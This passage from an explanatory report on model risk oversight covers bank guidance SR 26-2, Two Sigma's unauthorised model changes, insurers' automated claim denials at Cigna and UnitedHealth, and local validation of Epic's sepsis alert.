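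A compliance officer without technical fluency cannot provide effective challenge alone, because competence is one of its requirements. But the officer may be able to supply some of what the specialists at JPMorgan lacked, by refusing to let a deadline shorten the tests or by checking each month whether the promised automation has happened.

### What changed in 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge but is slightly more demanding about who provides it. It replaces the "informed parties" of 2011 with "objective experts", who need appropriate expertise, sufficient independence, and enough standing to bring about change.

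The guidance now covers less. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also apply to smaller banks that use many complex models. They define a model as a *complex* quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories, and they exclude simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules without such theories. The JPMorgan model would still count because it applied statistical theory, whatever software it ran on, but the faulty step was simple arithmetic in a spreadsheet. A bank that validated the theory and treated the surrounding calculations as out of scope could miss the same error.

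The narrower definition also affects systems that compliance departments run. The guidance doesn't cover a program that flags every cash deposit above a set amount, because that is a fixed rule, but it does cover one that estimates the probability of money laundering from a customer's history. The agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on how model risk principles apply to systems for detecting money laundering. A compliance officer who is responsible for such a system may now have to decide whether it is a model, which is partly a technical question.

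The agencies say they excluded generative and agentic AI because these systems are new and changing quickly. Other kinds of AI remain in scope, so the full set of principles applies to a machine-learning model that predicts loan defaults, but not to an AI agent that reads loan applications and recommends which to refuse. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. Such a request invites comments but does not itself set standards.

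Under the guidance, a bank that buys a model from a vendor should understand the model's design, the data behind it and its performance, and should keep comparing its outputs with what happens to the bank's own customers. The bank can make that comparison even if the vendor keeps the code secret. Hospitals that bought a sepsis alert from their records vendor, a case discussed later, needed something similar. If the bank adjusts the model to suit its business, it should also document and justify the changes.

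SR 26-2 allows a bank with an urgent business need to use a model before validation is complete. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people who rely on it, and consider extra controls such as restricting its use. JPMorgan's investment office would surely have called its need urgent. A cautious bank could have run both models side by side and kept applying the limit to the higher figure until the reviewers had explained the difference.

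### Is the lighter approach better?

The agencies say that non-compliance with SR 26-2 "will not result in supervisory criticism", but they can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. This is a smaller change than it looks, because supervisory guidance never had the force of law, and under rules the agencies adopted in 2021, examiners do not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. But SR 11-7 read like a set of instructions, and many banks treated it as one. For example, it called for a review of each model at least once a year, while under the new guidance the frequency depends on the model and its purpose.

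The agencies cite their supervisory experience, industry comments and advances in modelling as reasons for the change. Small banks have a reasonable complaint about the old approach. In 2025 the OCC had to clarify that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year, which suggests that some bankers or examiners had read it that way. Larger banks have also complained about the cost of regulatory scrutiny, and some have run parallel models, one for their own decisions and one to satisfy the regulator. Reviewers who spend their time documenting minor models have less time to examine the models that could lose billions.

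The London Whale supports this side of the argument to some extent. JPMorgan had an independent Model Review Group, a formal approval process and detailed guidance, but none of these led anyone to compare two numbers, and the group's review was poor. The agencies write in SR 26-2 that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on the reviewers' position in the organisation.

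The objection to lighter guidance is that it weakens reviewers' influence. A reviewer who wants to delay a profitable model has to persuade colleagues who may be more senior and better paid. Under strict guidance, the reviewer can point out that an examiner will ask for the missing test. Without that threat, the reviewer has only a technical argument, which a business unit under pressure can answer with one of its own. The agencies can still punish unsafe practices, but that helps the reviewer less, because the danger of skipping one test is hard to show in advance and may become clear only after a large loss.

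Leaving out generative AI is also awkward, because a bank may have less experience with these tools than with any others it uses. The agencies can fairly reply that principles written for models that output a number do not apply neatly to systems that write text or carry out tasks, and that premature standards could push banks into pointless paperwork. But effective challenge does not depend on the type of model, so the agencies could have kept that principle for generative and agentic systems while leaving the methods open.

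It is too early to compare losses under the two regimes. The lighter approach is probably harmless at a bank whose management already wants to hear about faulty models, and it may save the bank some money. The risk is at banks whose management would rather not hear about them, where reviewers most need outside support.

### Two Sigma's known weakness

Two Sigma, a New York investment firm that trades using computer models, had plenty of technically fluent staff. By March 2019, employees had recognised that people at the firm could change the settings of live trading models without adequate controls, but the firm did not fix the problem until August 2023. On 16 January 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued an order against two of Two Sigma's advisory companies over this weakness.

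The SEC found that, in the meantime, one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, and the firm made investment decisions for clients that it would not otherwise have made. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that had lost money. The two companies also agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, without admitting or denying the findings.

Unlike JPMorgan's reviewers, who missed an error, Two Sigma's employees found the weakness, but the firm left it in place for more than four years. SR 11-7, the bank regulators' guidance, did not cover Two Sigma, an investment adviser, but in its terms the employees had competence without enough influence. Better modelling skills would have added little. The SEC faulted the firm for lacking written policies to deal with the weakness and for failing to supervise the employee, which are both ordinary compliance matters.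 A compliance officer who did not understand the trading models could still have asked who was able to change them, whether anybody had to approve the changes, and why the controls had not improved since the year before.

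## Health insurers whose reviewers signed off automated denials

American health insurers can refuse to pay for care that they judge not medically necessary, but in many states a doctor must first review the refusal. Insurers employ doctors, called medical directors, to do this. At Cigna and at a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, medical directors were responsible for reviewing denials that came from an automated system. They had the training to recognise a bad denial and the formal authority to stop it.

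### How Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches

Cigna's system is called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described it from internal documents and interviews with former employees. Cigna had built it more than a decade earlier to save money on small claims. Normally a nurse screened a claim before a medical director reviewed it, which could cost a few hundred dollars per denial. Paying for a cheap test therefore cost Cigna less than denying the claim.

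PxDx removed most of that cost. Cigna listed the tests and procedures it would accept for particular illnesses. When a claim arrived after treatment, software compared the procedure with the diagnosis. If they matched, Cigna could pay automatically; otherwise, the software sent the claim to a medical director for denial. The director signed these denials in batches, and each patient received a letter saying that the treatment was not medically necessary.

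Former Cigna employees said the company's doctors saw no patient records when they signed off denials. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". Company documents show more than 300,000 denials over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. The doctors therefore spent about 100 hours on them in total, compared with the 50,000 hours they would have needed at ten minutes per claim.

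Cigna made the real medical judgment earlier, when it decided which procedures to accept for which diagnoses. In 2014, for example, staff estimated that adding a test for nerve damage to PxDx would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save roughly $2.4 million, and Cigna added it. A list of accepted pairs may be right for most patients but wrong for one whose notes explain why the test was needed. A reviewing doctor is supposed to find that patient, but Cigna's doctors did not have the notes.

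Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test in 2021 that confirmed his doctor's suspicion of vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it necessary, and Cigna paid. The second doctor's letter cited his records, so opening a patient's file does not guarantee a sensible decision.

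Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and it disputed that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that these reviews happen after treatment and so do not stop anyone from getting care. After members sued, Cigna said it uses the technology to verify coding, The Hospitalist reports. The company's position that PxDx is simple code matching and not AI fits the published description. But a mismatch between two codes cannot show that a particular patient did not need a test, which is the reason the denial letters gave. Medicare and Medicaid also block wrongly coded claims automatically, but they do not use that system to reject claims on medical grounds.

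A compliance officer could have spotted the problem without understanding medicine or software. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards of their PxDx cases, and one director denied 121,000 claims in two months. Working on nothing else for eight hours a day over 40 days, that doctor would have had less than ten seconds per claim. But Cigna's lawyers had already cleared the system. A former executive who helped conceive it said his team thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone", but the legal department told them it was OK.

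### How UnitedHealth forecast nursing stays

UnitedHealth's system made a prediction, and the prediction's effect on denials is harder to trace. The patients had Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. After a hospital stay, some needed weeks of daily nursing or rehabilitation in a skilled nursing facility. UnitedHealth's naviHealth unit (rebranded as Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's) managed those stays.

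naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, compares a new patient with a database of about six million others (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*). It then estimates how long the patient will stay, how much therapy they will need and where they will go afterwards. One patient's report from June 2019 projected a stay of 16.6 days, based on similar patients. Some of those patients will have needed longer, and the forecast cannot show whether this patient would too. According to the patient's attorney, naviHealth denied further coverage on the 17th day.

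UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) denies that nH Predict's forecast determines coverage. According to the memorandum, about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, work with patients and facilities and can approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator cannot establish that care is necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, who apply Medicare's criteria to the patient's clinical information without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators use the forecast to plan for discharge and to help set dates for reviewing whether a stay should continue.

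Those dates could lead to more wrongful denials even if doctors make every denial and never look at a forecast. Suppose that doctors wrongly end coverage in 5 percent of reviews and that the reviews are independent. A patient reviewed once has a 5 percent chance of a wrongful denial. If a short forecast leads to four reviews during the same stay, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent.

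Reported targets gave coordinators another reason to follow the forecast. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, cites reporting by the news site STAT that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the projected days. Staff who missed it risked discipline. One percent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours, so the target makes sense only as an average over many patients. A coordinator who allowed one patient five extra days would have to make up for them with shorter stays for other patients. Coordinators could not deny care themselves, but they could refer more cases to someone with the authority to do so.

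### The Senate's figures on denials

The Senate subcommittee that had investigated JPMorgan's trading losses also examined Medicare Advantage. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, covers prior authorization, the approval an insurer requires before care begins. UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth Group's insurance business, denied 8.7 percent of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2019 and 22.7 percent in 2022. Its denial rates for skilled nursing facilities can be compared with those of its two largest competitors.

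| Share of requests for skilled nursing facilities denied | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Humana | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| CVS | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |

UnitedHealthcare's denials in this category rose from about 3,000 to about 34,000 a year, while its denial rate for all types of care barely changed, from 7.3 to 7.6 percent. Regulators collected only the overall rate, which, like the hiring tool's error rate, was an average that did not show where the change occurred.

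Something clearly changed at UnitedHealthcare, but these figures do not show that nH Predict caused the change. They count refused admissions, whereas the dispute over nH Predict is mostly about when coverage ends. According to a company presentation from January 2022, coordinators completed nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the document was wrong if it meant that the algorithm decided admissions. CVS also denied a larger share of requests than UnitedHealthcare in every year.

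A rise in denials also does not show that the new denials were wrong. In 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a different automated model and found that reviewers worked faster and denied more requests. According to the minutes, denials rose because of evidence that the original reviewers had missed. That may be true, but someone would have to reread the files to check.

### What override rates can show

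The override rate is the share of a system's outputs that reviewers change. A low rate can result from either an accurate system or rubber-stamping, though critics often treat it as a sign of rubber-stamping. Suppose software proposes 1,000 denials and doctors reverse 10 of them, an override rate of 1 percent. If only those 10 were wrong, the doctors caught every error, but if 200 were wrong, they caught one in twenty.

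To distinguish the two cases, somebody has to recheck denials that the doctors let stand. A careful second reviewer who checked a random 100 of those 990 denials would find no errors in the first case and about 19 in the second.

A doctor who has 1.2 seconds and no file cannot catch an error that only the file reveals, so a low override rate under PxDx would be almost no evidence of its accuracy. A high rate is also ambiguous, because it may come from attentive doctors correcting a poor system or from doctors wrongly overruling a good one.

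### What successful appeals can show

Appeals seem to offer an independent check on denials. By Potter's figures, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, patients or their doctors appealed about 12 percent, and more than 80 percent of those appeals succeeded. That success rate covers only the denials that were appealed, so it doesn't establish that four in five of all denials were wrong.

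Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, of which 120 are appealed and 96 are reversed. Nobody examines the 880 that are not appealed. If the appeals are decided correctly, the error rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 9.6 percent, if every unappealed denial was right, to 97.6 percent, if every one was wrong.

The true figure could be near the top or the bottom of the range, depending on who appeals. If patients who appeal are typical of everyone denied, about 800 of the 1,000 denials were wrong. But people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Suppose that only 130 denials were wrong, and that 96 of those patients appealed, along with 24 of the other 870. If the 96 won and the 24 lost, the success rate would still be 80 percent, but only 13 percent of the denials would have been wrong.

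Auditors can avoid this problem by drawing their own sample. The inspector general of the US health department examined a sample of prior authorization requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had denied in 2019, and found that 13 percent should have been approved. That figure covers several insurers and doesn't measure nH Predict's error rate specifically, but it is a better guide to the general error rate than the appeals are. A successful appeal also doesn't necessarily show that the first reviewer made a mistake, because the doctor may have sent records that the reviewer never had.

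The claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" rests on the same weak inference. The figure comes from a lawsuit against UnitedHealth and refers to the share of challenged denials that were reversed. According to the complaint, only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. Together, these figures imply that fewer than two in every 1,000 denials were reversed, and the accuracy of the rest is unknown. The 0.2 percent may also be wrong for these Medicare Advantage patients. It matches a figure PBS reported for 49 million denials by health insurers in 2021, while Medicare Advantage members appealed just under 10 percent of denied requests in 2022.

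An insurer can also lower its reversal rate without treating most patients better. In December 2022 and January 2023, UnitedHealthcare staff discussed using machine learning to flag cases similar to ones patients had appealed. The stated aim was to make the correct decision early. But if reviewers take extra care only with patients who are likely to appeal, fewer appeals will succeed while other patients will still be wrongly denied. Cigna expected appeals of only 5 percent of its PxDx denials.

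### Where the lawsuits stand

Two families filed the "90%" lawsuit, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The surviving claims concern the insurance contract, which promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the court will consider who made them rather than whether Lokken needed more care. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the families argue that members overpaid for a human review they did not receive.

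The most useful development so far is the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* of 9 March 2026, which requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors, on the goals and projected savings of nH Predict, and on oversight by the company's internal AI Review Board. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the source code. The personnel records are probably more useful in this dispute, since the code cannot show whether an employee felt free to disagree with nH Predict's forecast.

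Georgetown Law's list of major filings, which runs to 18 September 2026, shows no ruling on whether the case can proceed as a class action and no final judgment. On 1 September the court let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which restricts challenges to prices a company has filed with a regulator. The *Scheduling Order* (2026) also gave the families until 14 October to disclose their experts. Under the timetable set in May, the case was due to be ready for trial in December 2027, but the judge has since asked both sides to propose new dates.

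Cigna faces a separate suit over PxDx in California. The *Minute Order* (2026) of 29 April gave the plaintiffs until 15 October to seek class status and scheduled written arguments into February 2027. After the 2023 report, a House committee asked Cigna for documents, and several state and federal regulators looked into whether PxDx was legal, ProPublica reported. Maryland's insurance regulator said that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would struggle to comply with state law.

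### Laws that require a clinician's decision

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect on 1 January 2025. Under the law, only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny care as medically unnecessary. A tool used in the review must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and may not rely solely on group data. The law covers AI, algorithms and "other software", so an insurer can't avoid it by arguing that its system only matches codes. State regulators may inspect the tools.

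Texas's SB 815, passed in 2025, prohibits using an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly". Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to individually review each denial made on medical grounds and use independent judgment. The Arizona wording comes closest to describing what went wrong with PxDx, because signing 50 denials in a batch is hard to call individual review.

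These state laws leave out many patients. Federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage, so SB 1120 would not have protected Lokken had he lived in California. State insurance laws also generally do not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to administer the plan.

In February 2024, the federal agency in charge of Medicare Advantage issued a memo allowing insurers to use AI to help predict how long a patient will stay, but requiring them to judge medical necessity by the individual's circumstances. The Senate subcommittee objected that the agency had not explained how to keep the prediction from influencing the decision. The subcommittee recommended that insurers disclose how they use such tools and that their internal committees write rules to protect reviewers from pressure.

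### Would a qualified reviewer be enough?

Doctors signed the PxDx denials because many states already required a doctor's review when Cigna introduced the system. A lack of technical fluency did not cause this failure. Physicians who were also expert programmers would have made little difference, because they would still have had about a second per case and no patient file.

naviHealth's doctors were not obviously as short of time as Cigna's. UnitedHealthcare's 2022 denial rates imply about 74,000 denied requests for care after a hospital stay. That is about 610 a year for each of today's 122 medical directors, or fewer than three per working day. The true workload is higher, because they also review requests that they approve, patients already in a facility, and members of other insurers' plans, but it is still far below Cigna's. The reported pressure at naviHealth fell on the coordinators,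 who decided when to review a patient and whether to refer the case, so a law about who may sign a denial does not affect it.

If a regulator made sure that doctors opened each file, insurers would find different claims worth denying. Cigna estimated that it saved about $135 on each nerve test it denied, but an ordinary review could cost a few hundred dollars, so it would usually do better to pay for the test. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who led the creation of PxDx, objects that manual review adds administrative expense and that some of the denied care is unnecessary or even harmful. That is a fair argument for checking cheap claims automatically, but it doesn't justify telling patients that a physician has judged their care unnecessary. The insurer could instead say that the codes do not match and ask the patient's doctor to correct or explain them.

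Enforcing a duty of individual review also requires evidence about the reviewers. An inspector who examined only the PxDx software would have found a list of codes and missed the doctors' monthly scorecards, which showed how many claims each doctor had denied.

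## A hospital sepsis alert supplied by the records vendor

Cigna and UnitedHealth could examine their own systems, but many hospitals have to oversee predictive models that another company built, often the one that supplies their patient records software. Researchers have tested one such model, the Epic Sepsis Model, at many hospitals. Their results show how much an overseer can learn about a purchased tool without knowing how it works.

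Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Its early signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, are common to many illnesses, so doctors and nurses can miss it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites research that links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4 percent increase in mortality. An accurate alert that came a few hours early could therefore save lives.

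### What the model does and what a committee can see

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital records software, released the model in 2018. Every 15 minutes, the model uses the patient's record to calculate a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100. If the score reaches a threshold, the software alerts the staff. The first version was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input, such as a temperature or a laboratory result, by a fixed weight and converts the total into a risk.

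One of the score's inputs was whether the patient was receiving antibiotics. Doctors who suspect sepsis order antibiotics, so the score could rise because a doctor had already noticed the problem. A test that ignored this timing would count the resulting alert as a success, even though it came too late to help.

Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model as part of their records software. This was convenient because the software already held the data the model needed. But switching on a feature of an existing system may attract less scrutiny than buying a separate product, which normally requires someone to compare suppliers and justify the cost.

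A hospital's quality or safety committee could see the scores, the alerts and the threshold. Epic has said that administrators at customer hospitals could also look up the formula and its inputs. But the formula does not show how many of the hospital's septic patients the alert caught and how many it missed. To find that out, somebody has to compare the alerts with what happened to the patients.

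### The Michigan test

Researchers at the University of Michigan's hospital system made this comparison in Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They examined the records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients over about ten months in 2018 and 2019. They identified sepsis using criteria from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and from Medicare, then checked whether the model had raised an alert beforehand.

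The Michigan researchers measured overall accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen stay with sepsis than to a randomly chosen stay without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 in its documentation, but the researchers found 0.63.

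An AUC means little to most committees, but the counts behind it are easier to use. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these, or 67 percent, according to a summary by the NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute. It caught the other 843, a sensitivity of 33 percent. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18 percent of the total. For every 1,000 stays, that works out as follows:

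| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 775 | 934 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

A quality officer can read this table without training in machine learning. The alert missed two septic patients for every one it caught, and staff had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Flagging 181 patients at random would have caught about 12 of the 66 with sepsis, so the model did only modestly better than chance.

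The officer can also ask how many of the 22 correct alerts were useful. In the Michigan data, only 183 of the 843 septic patients whom the model caught had not received timely antibiotics. That is about 5 of the 22 per 1,000 stays. The other 17 patients received timely antibiotics, so their alerts probably added little. Of the 181 patients who had alerts, then, about 5 might have received better treatment as a result.

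Whether the alert is worth the extra work depends on the hospital. If a nurse can rule out sepsis in two minutes, checking 181 patients takes about six hours, which is worthwhile if it saves even one life. But if constant false alarms teach nurses to ignore the alerts, the hospital still has the extra work and gets little of the benefit. A quality officer is well placed to make this judgment, because it concerns workload and harm to patients rather than the design of the model.

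The officer still needs clinicians' help to build the table. They have to agree on what counts as sepsis and when it began, because an alert that comes after onset should not count as a prediction. A hospital could apply the definition automatically to all its records and have doctors check the results against a sample of charts.

### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the researchers had tested a hypothetical setup and left out the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. Tuning the threshold does change the results in the table, because a lower threshold catches more septic patients and produces more false alarms. But it can't change the AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients. The weights in the first version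 were fixed, so the model would still have ranked Michigan's patients poorly after a hospital adjusted the threshold.

The disagreement over the definition of sepsis is harder to settle. Epic had identified cases by billing codes, which hospitals assign for payment. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that a definition based on billing codes alone was imprecise and "not the one that is clinically meaningful." Epic's figure could therefore be accurate and still be a poor guide to how the model would perform on a ward.

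Results at other hospitals varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives an AUC range of 0.47 to 0.83 for earlier outside tests. At the low end, the model did slightly worse than guessing. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, by Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), is one of the critical evaluations and covers two county emergency departments in Houston. A hospital that relied on a published average would not have known where in this range its own results fell.

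Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of those before it, and hospitals can train it on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency department visits at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with or better than the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The old version scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients, lower than the new one at every site.

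To compare the four systems, the researchers set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60 percent of septic patients. The 60 percent is therefore a choice made for the test, and nobody should read it as an improvement on the 33 percent of 2021. What differed was the number of alerts needed to reach it. Their results imply roughly these numbers for every 1,000 visits:

| Health system | Septic patients | Caught | Missed | Patients with an alert |
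|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 41 | 25 | 16 | 190 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 64 | 38 | 26 | 150 |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 35 | 21 | 14 | 80 |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 18 | 11 | 7 | 50 |

Michigan's staff would have had to assess nearly eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, while Emory's would have had to assess four. The threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more septic patients. The researchers think the model is better at predicting sepsis that begins outside the hospital than sepsis that develops in patients who are already seriously ill, which would explain some of the variation.

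The table leaves out patients who became septic in the first hour without having had a blood count. The researchers excluded them because Epic advises against using the new model's scores in that hour without one. These patients made up 30 percent of septic patients at Michigan. If the model catches 60 percent of the remaining 70 percent, it catches only 42 percent of all septic patients. A quality officer should therefore ask which patients a vendor's accuracy figure leaves out. The omission may matter less in practice, since doctors are most likely to recognise sepsis in people who arrive with obvious signs of it.

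Counting patients also understates the staff's workload, because one patient can set off many alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues calculated that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours substantially reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were false.

Even a good table does not show that the alert saves lives. The 2026 study was not designed to measure deaths, and its accuracy figures may be slightly too high, because an alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis partly depended on those orders. The rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the hospitals adopted the new model, which suggests that any inflation from this was small.

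As of August 2025, Epic counted 95 healthcare organisations, with 731 hospitals, using the new version. More than 100 organisations still used the old one. The old version's AUC reached 0.84 at one of the four systems, so keeping it might be defensible at a hospital where it works well, but the hospital would need a local test to know whether it does.

### How many hospitals test their models

Survey data suggest that local testing is common but far from universal. In *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (2025), Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues analysed a 2023 American Hospital Association survey and found that 65 percent of hospitals used predictive models, and that 79 percent of these got models from their records vendor. Healthcare Dive reported that 61 percent of the hospitals using models had tested them for accuracy on their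 own data, and 44 percent had tested them for bias. So about 40 of every 100 US hospitals had tested their models' accuracy locally, and about 25 used models without having done so.

Hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to test their models, as were those that belonged to a larger health system. Hospitals that had built their own models were also more likely to test than those that used their records vendor's, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Technical fluency may explain this difference, since a hospital that can build a model employs people who know how to test one. But such hospitals also tend to be richer, and the survey cannot fully separate the effects of skill and money. The reasons the researchers suggested for skipping tests include cost, a lack of technical capacity, and a belief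 that the models can do little harm or that nobody requires a test, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*.

In the following year's survey, ASTP (2025), as the federal health IT office was then called, reported that 71 percent of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66 percent in 2023. Most of these hospitals evaluated models for accuracy and bias, but fewer did so for all or most of their models. A hospital that tested its sepsis alert but none of its other AI tools could truthfully say that it evaluates its AI.

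Three-quarters of hospitals told ASTP that several groups were accountable for evaluating predictive AI. Sharing accountability can bring clinicians, statisticians and compliance staff together, but each group may assume that another has done the test, as in the earlier hiring example.

Hospitals have meanwhile added tools that are harder to check. In 2024, 31.5 percent used generative AI built into their records system, and another 24.7 percent planned to within a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. A hospital can count a sepsis alert's errors because the alert is either right or wrong about a patient, but an AI-written summary of a patient's record can be mostly right and still leave out an important allergy, which someone has to read the record to notice.

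### How hospitals come to depend on the vendor

In August 2022 California's attorney general began asking hospitals how they dealt with racial bias in the software they bought. According to the California Department of Justice (2026), many hospitals relied on the vendor's own assessment that its tools were ethical and unbiased. They generally knew little about how the vendor had built its models, and reported that important information was often hidden behind "proprietary walls". Some had removed race from the data, but did not report checking whether this affected bias.

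Trade secrecy can stop a hospital from learning why a model fails, but the Michigan researchers counted 1,709 missed cases without needing Epic's cooperation. A committee that blames secrecy for its lack of error rates may not have asked anyone to measure them.

A contract can specify what the vendor must provide, such as test results for different groups of patients and notice of changes to the model. The hospital has the most bargaining power before it signs. Once its records are in the vendor's system, it can switch off a poor sepsis alert but cannot credibly threaten to replace the whole system because of it. A large hospital group may still get better terms than a small rural hospital.

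Updates can make an earlier test of the model obsolete. The Michigan study of the first Epic model used an alert threshold of 6. At Michigan, the second model needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60 percent of septic patients. The two scores are on different scales, so a hospital that changed models and kept its old threshold could have sent its nurses far too many alerts. Staff would have noticed a change this large, because hospitals trained the new version on their own data. But a vendor might make a smaller change, such as how the model treats a missing laboratory result, without the committee hearing about it. Changes at the hospital can have the same effect. For example, if the laboratory renames a test, the model may stop receiving its results. Repeating the count every few months would reveal a serious problem of either kind, but not its cause.

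Of the problems that come with depending on a vendor, the lack of local outcome data is the one a hospital can do most about. The records system logs each alert automatically, but it does not reliably record which patients had sepsis or when it began, and a small hospital may have no analyst to work this out. However, the hospital does not need a study as large as Michigan's. A hospital with 1,000 stays a year might have 66 septic patients. If the alert caught 22 of them, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 22 to 45 percent. The hospital could not use this result to choose between two similar products, but it could reject a claim that the alert catches 80 percent of cases. US regulators already recommend that banks make this kind of comparison for the models they buy.

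### The federal disclosure rule and its removal

For a short time, federal rules gave hospitals some of the information that vendors had kept to themselves. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies records software. Certification is voluntary, but nearly all American acute care hospitals outside the federal system use certified products. In late 2023, ONC finalised a rule requiring transparency about predictive AI in these products. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) calls this the first federal requirement of its kind.

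From January 2025, developers who supplied a predictive tool with their certified software had to give users 31 pieces of information about it, a set often called a model card. The card covered who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was meant for, its known risks, its training data, and how the developer had tested and would maintain it. ONC's *Decision support interventions* explains that the duty also applied to another company's model if the developer supplied it as part of its certified product. Under a separate requirement, developers had to manage the risks of these tools.

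ONC proposed removing both requirements in December 2025 and removed them in a final rule released on 26 October 2026. The proposal would have eliminated 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final rule eliminated only 14 and revised seven, but it still dropped the model card requirement, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The $1.55 billion is the government's estimate of savings from the whole rule, not just from ending model cards. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review of the rule by GAO, Congress's audit office.

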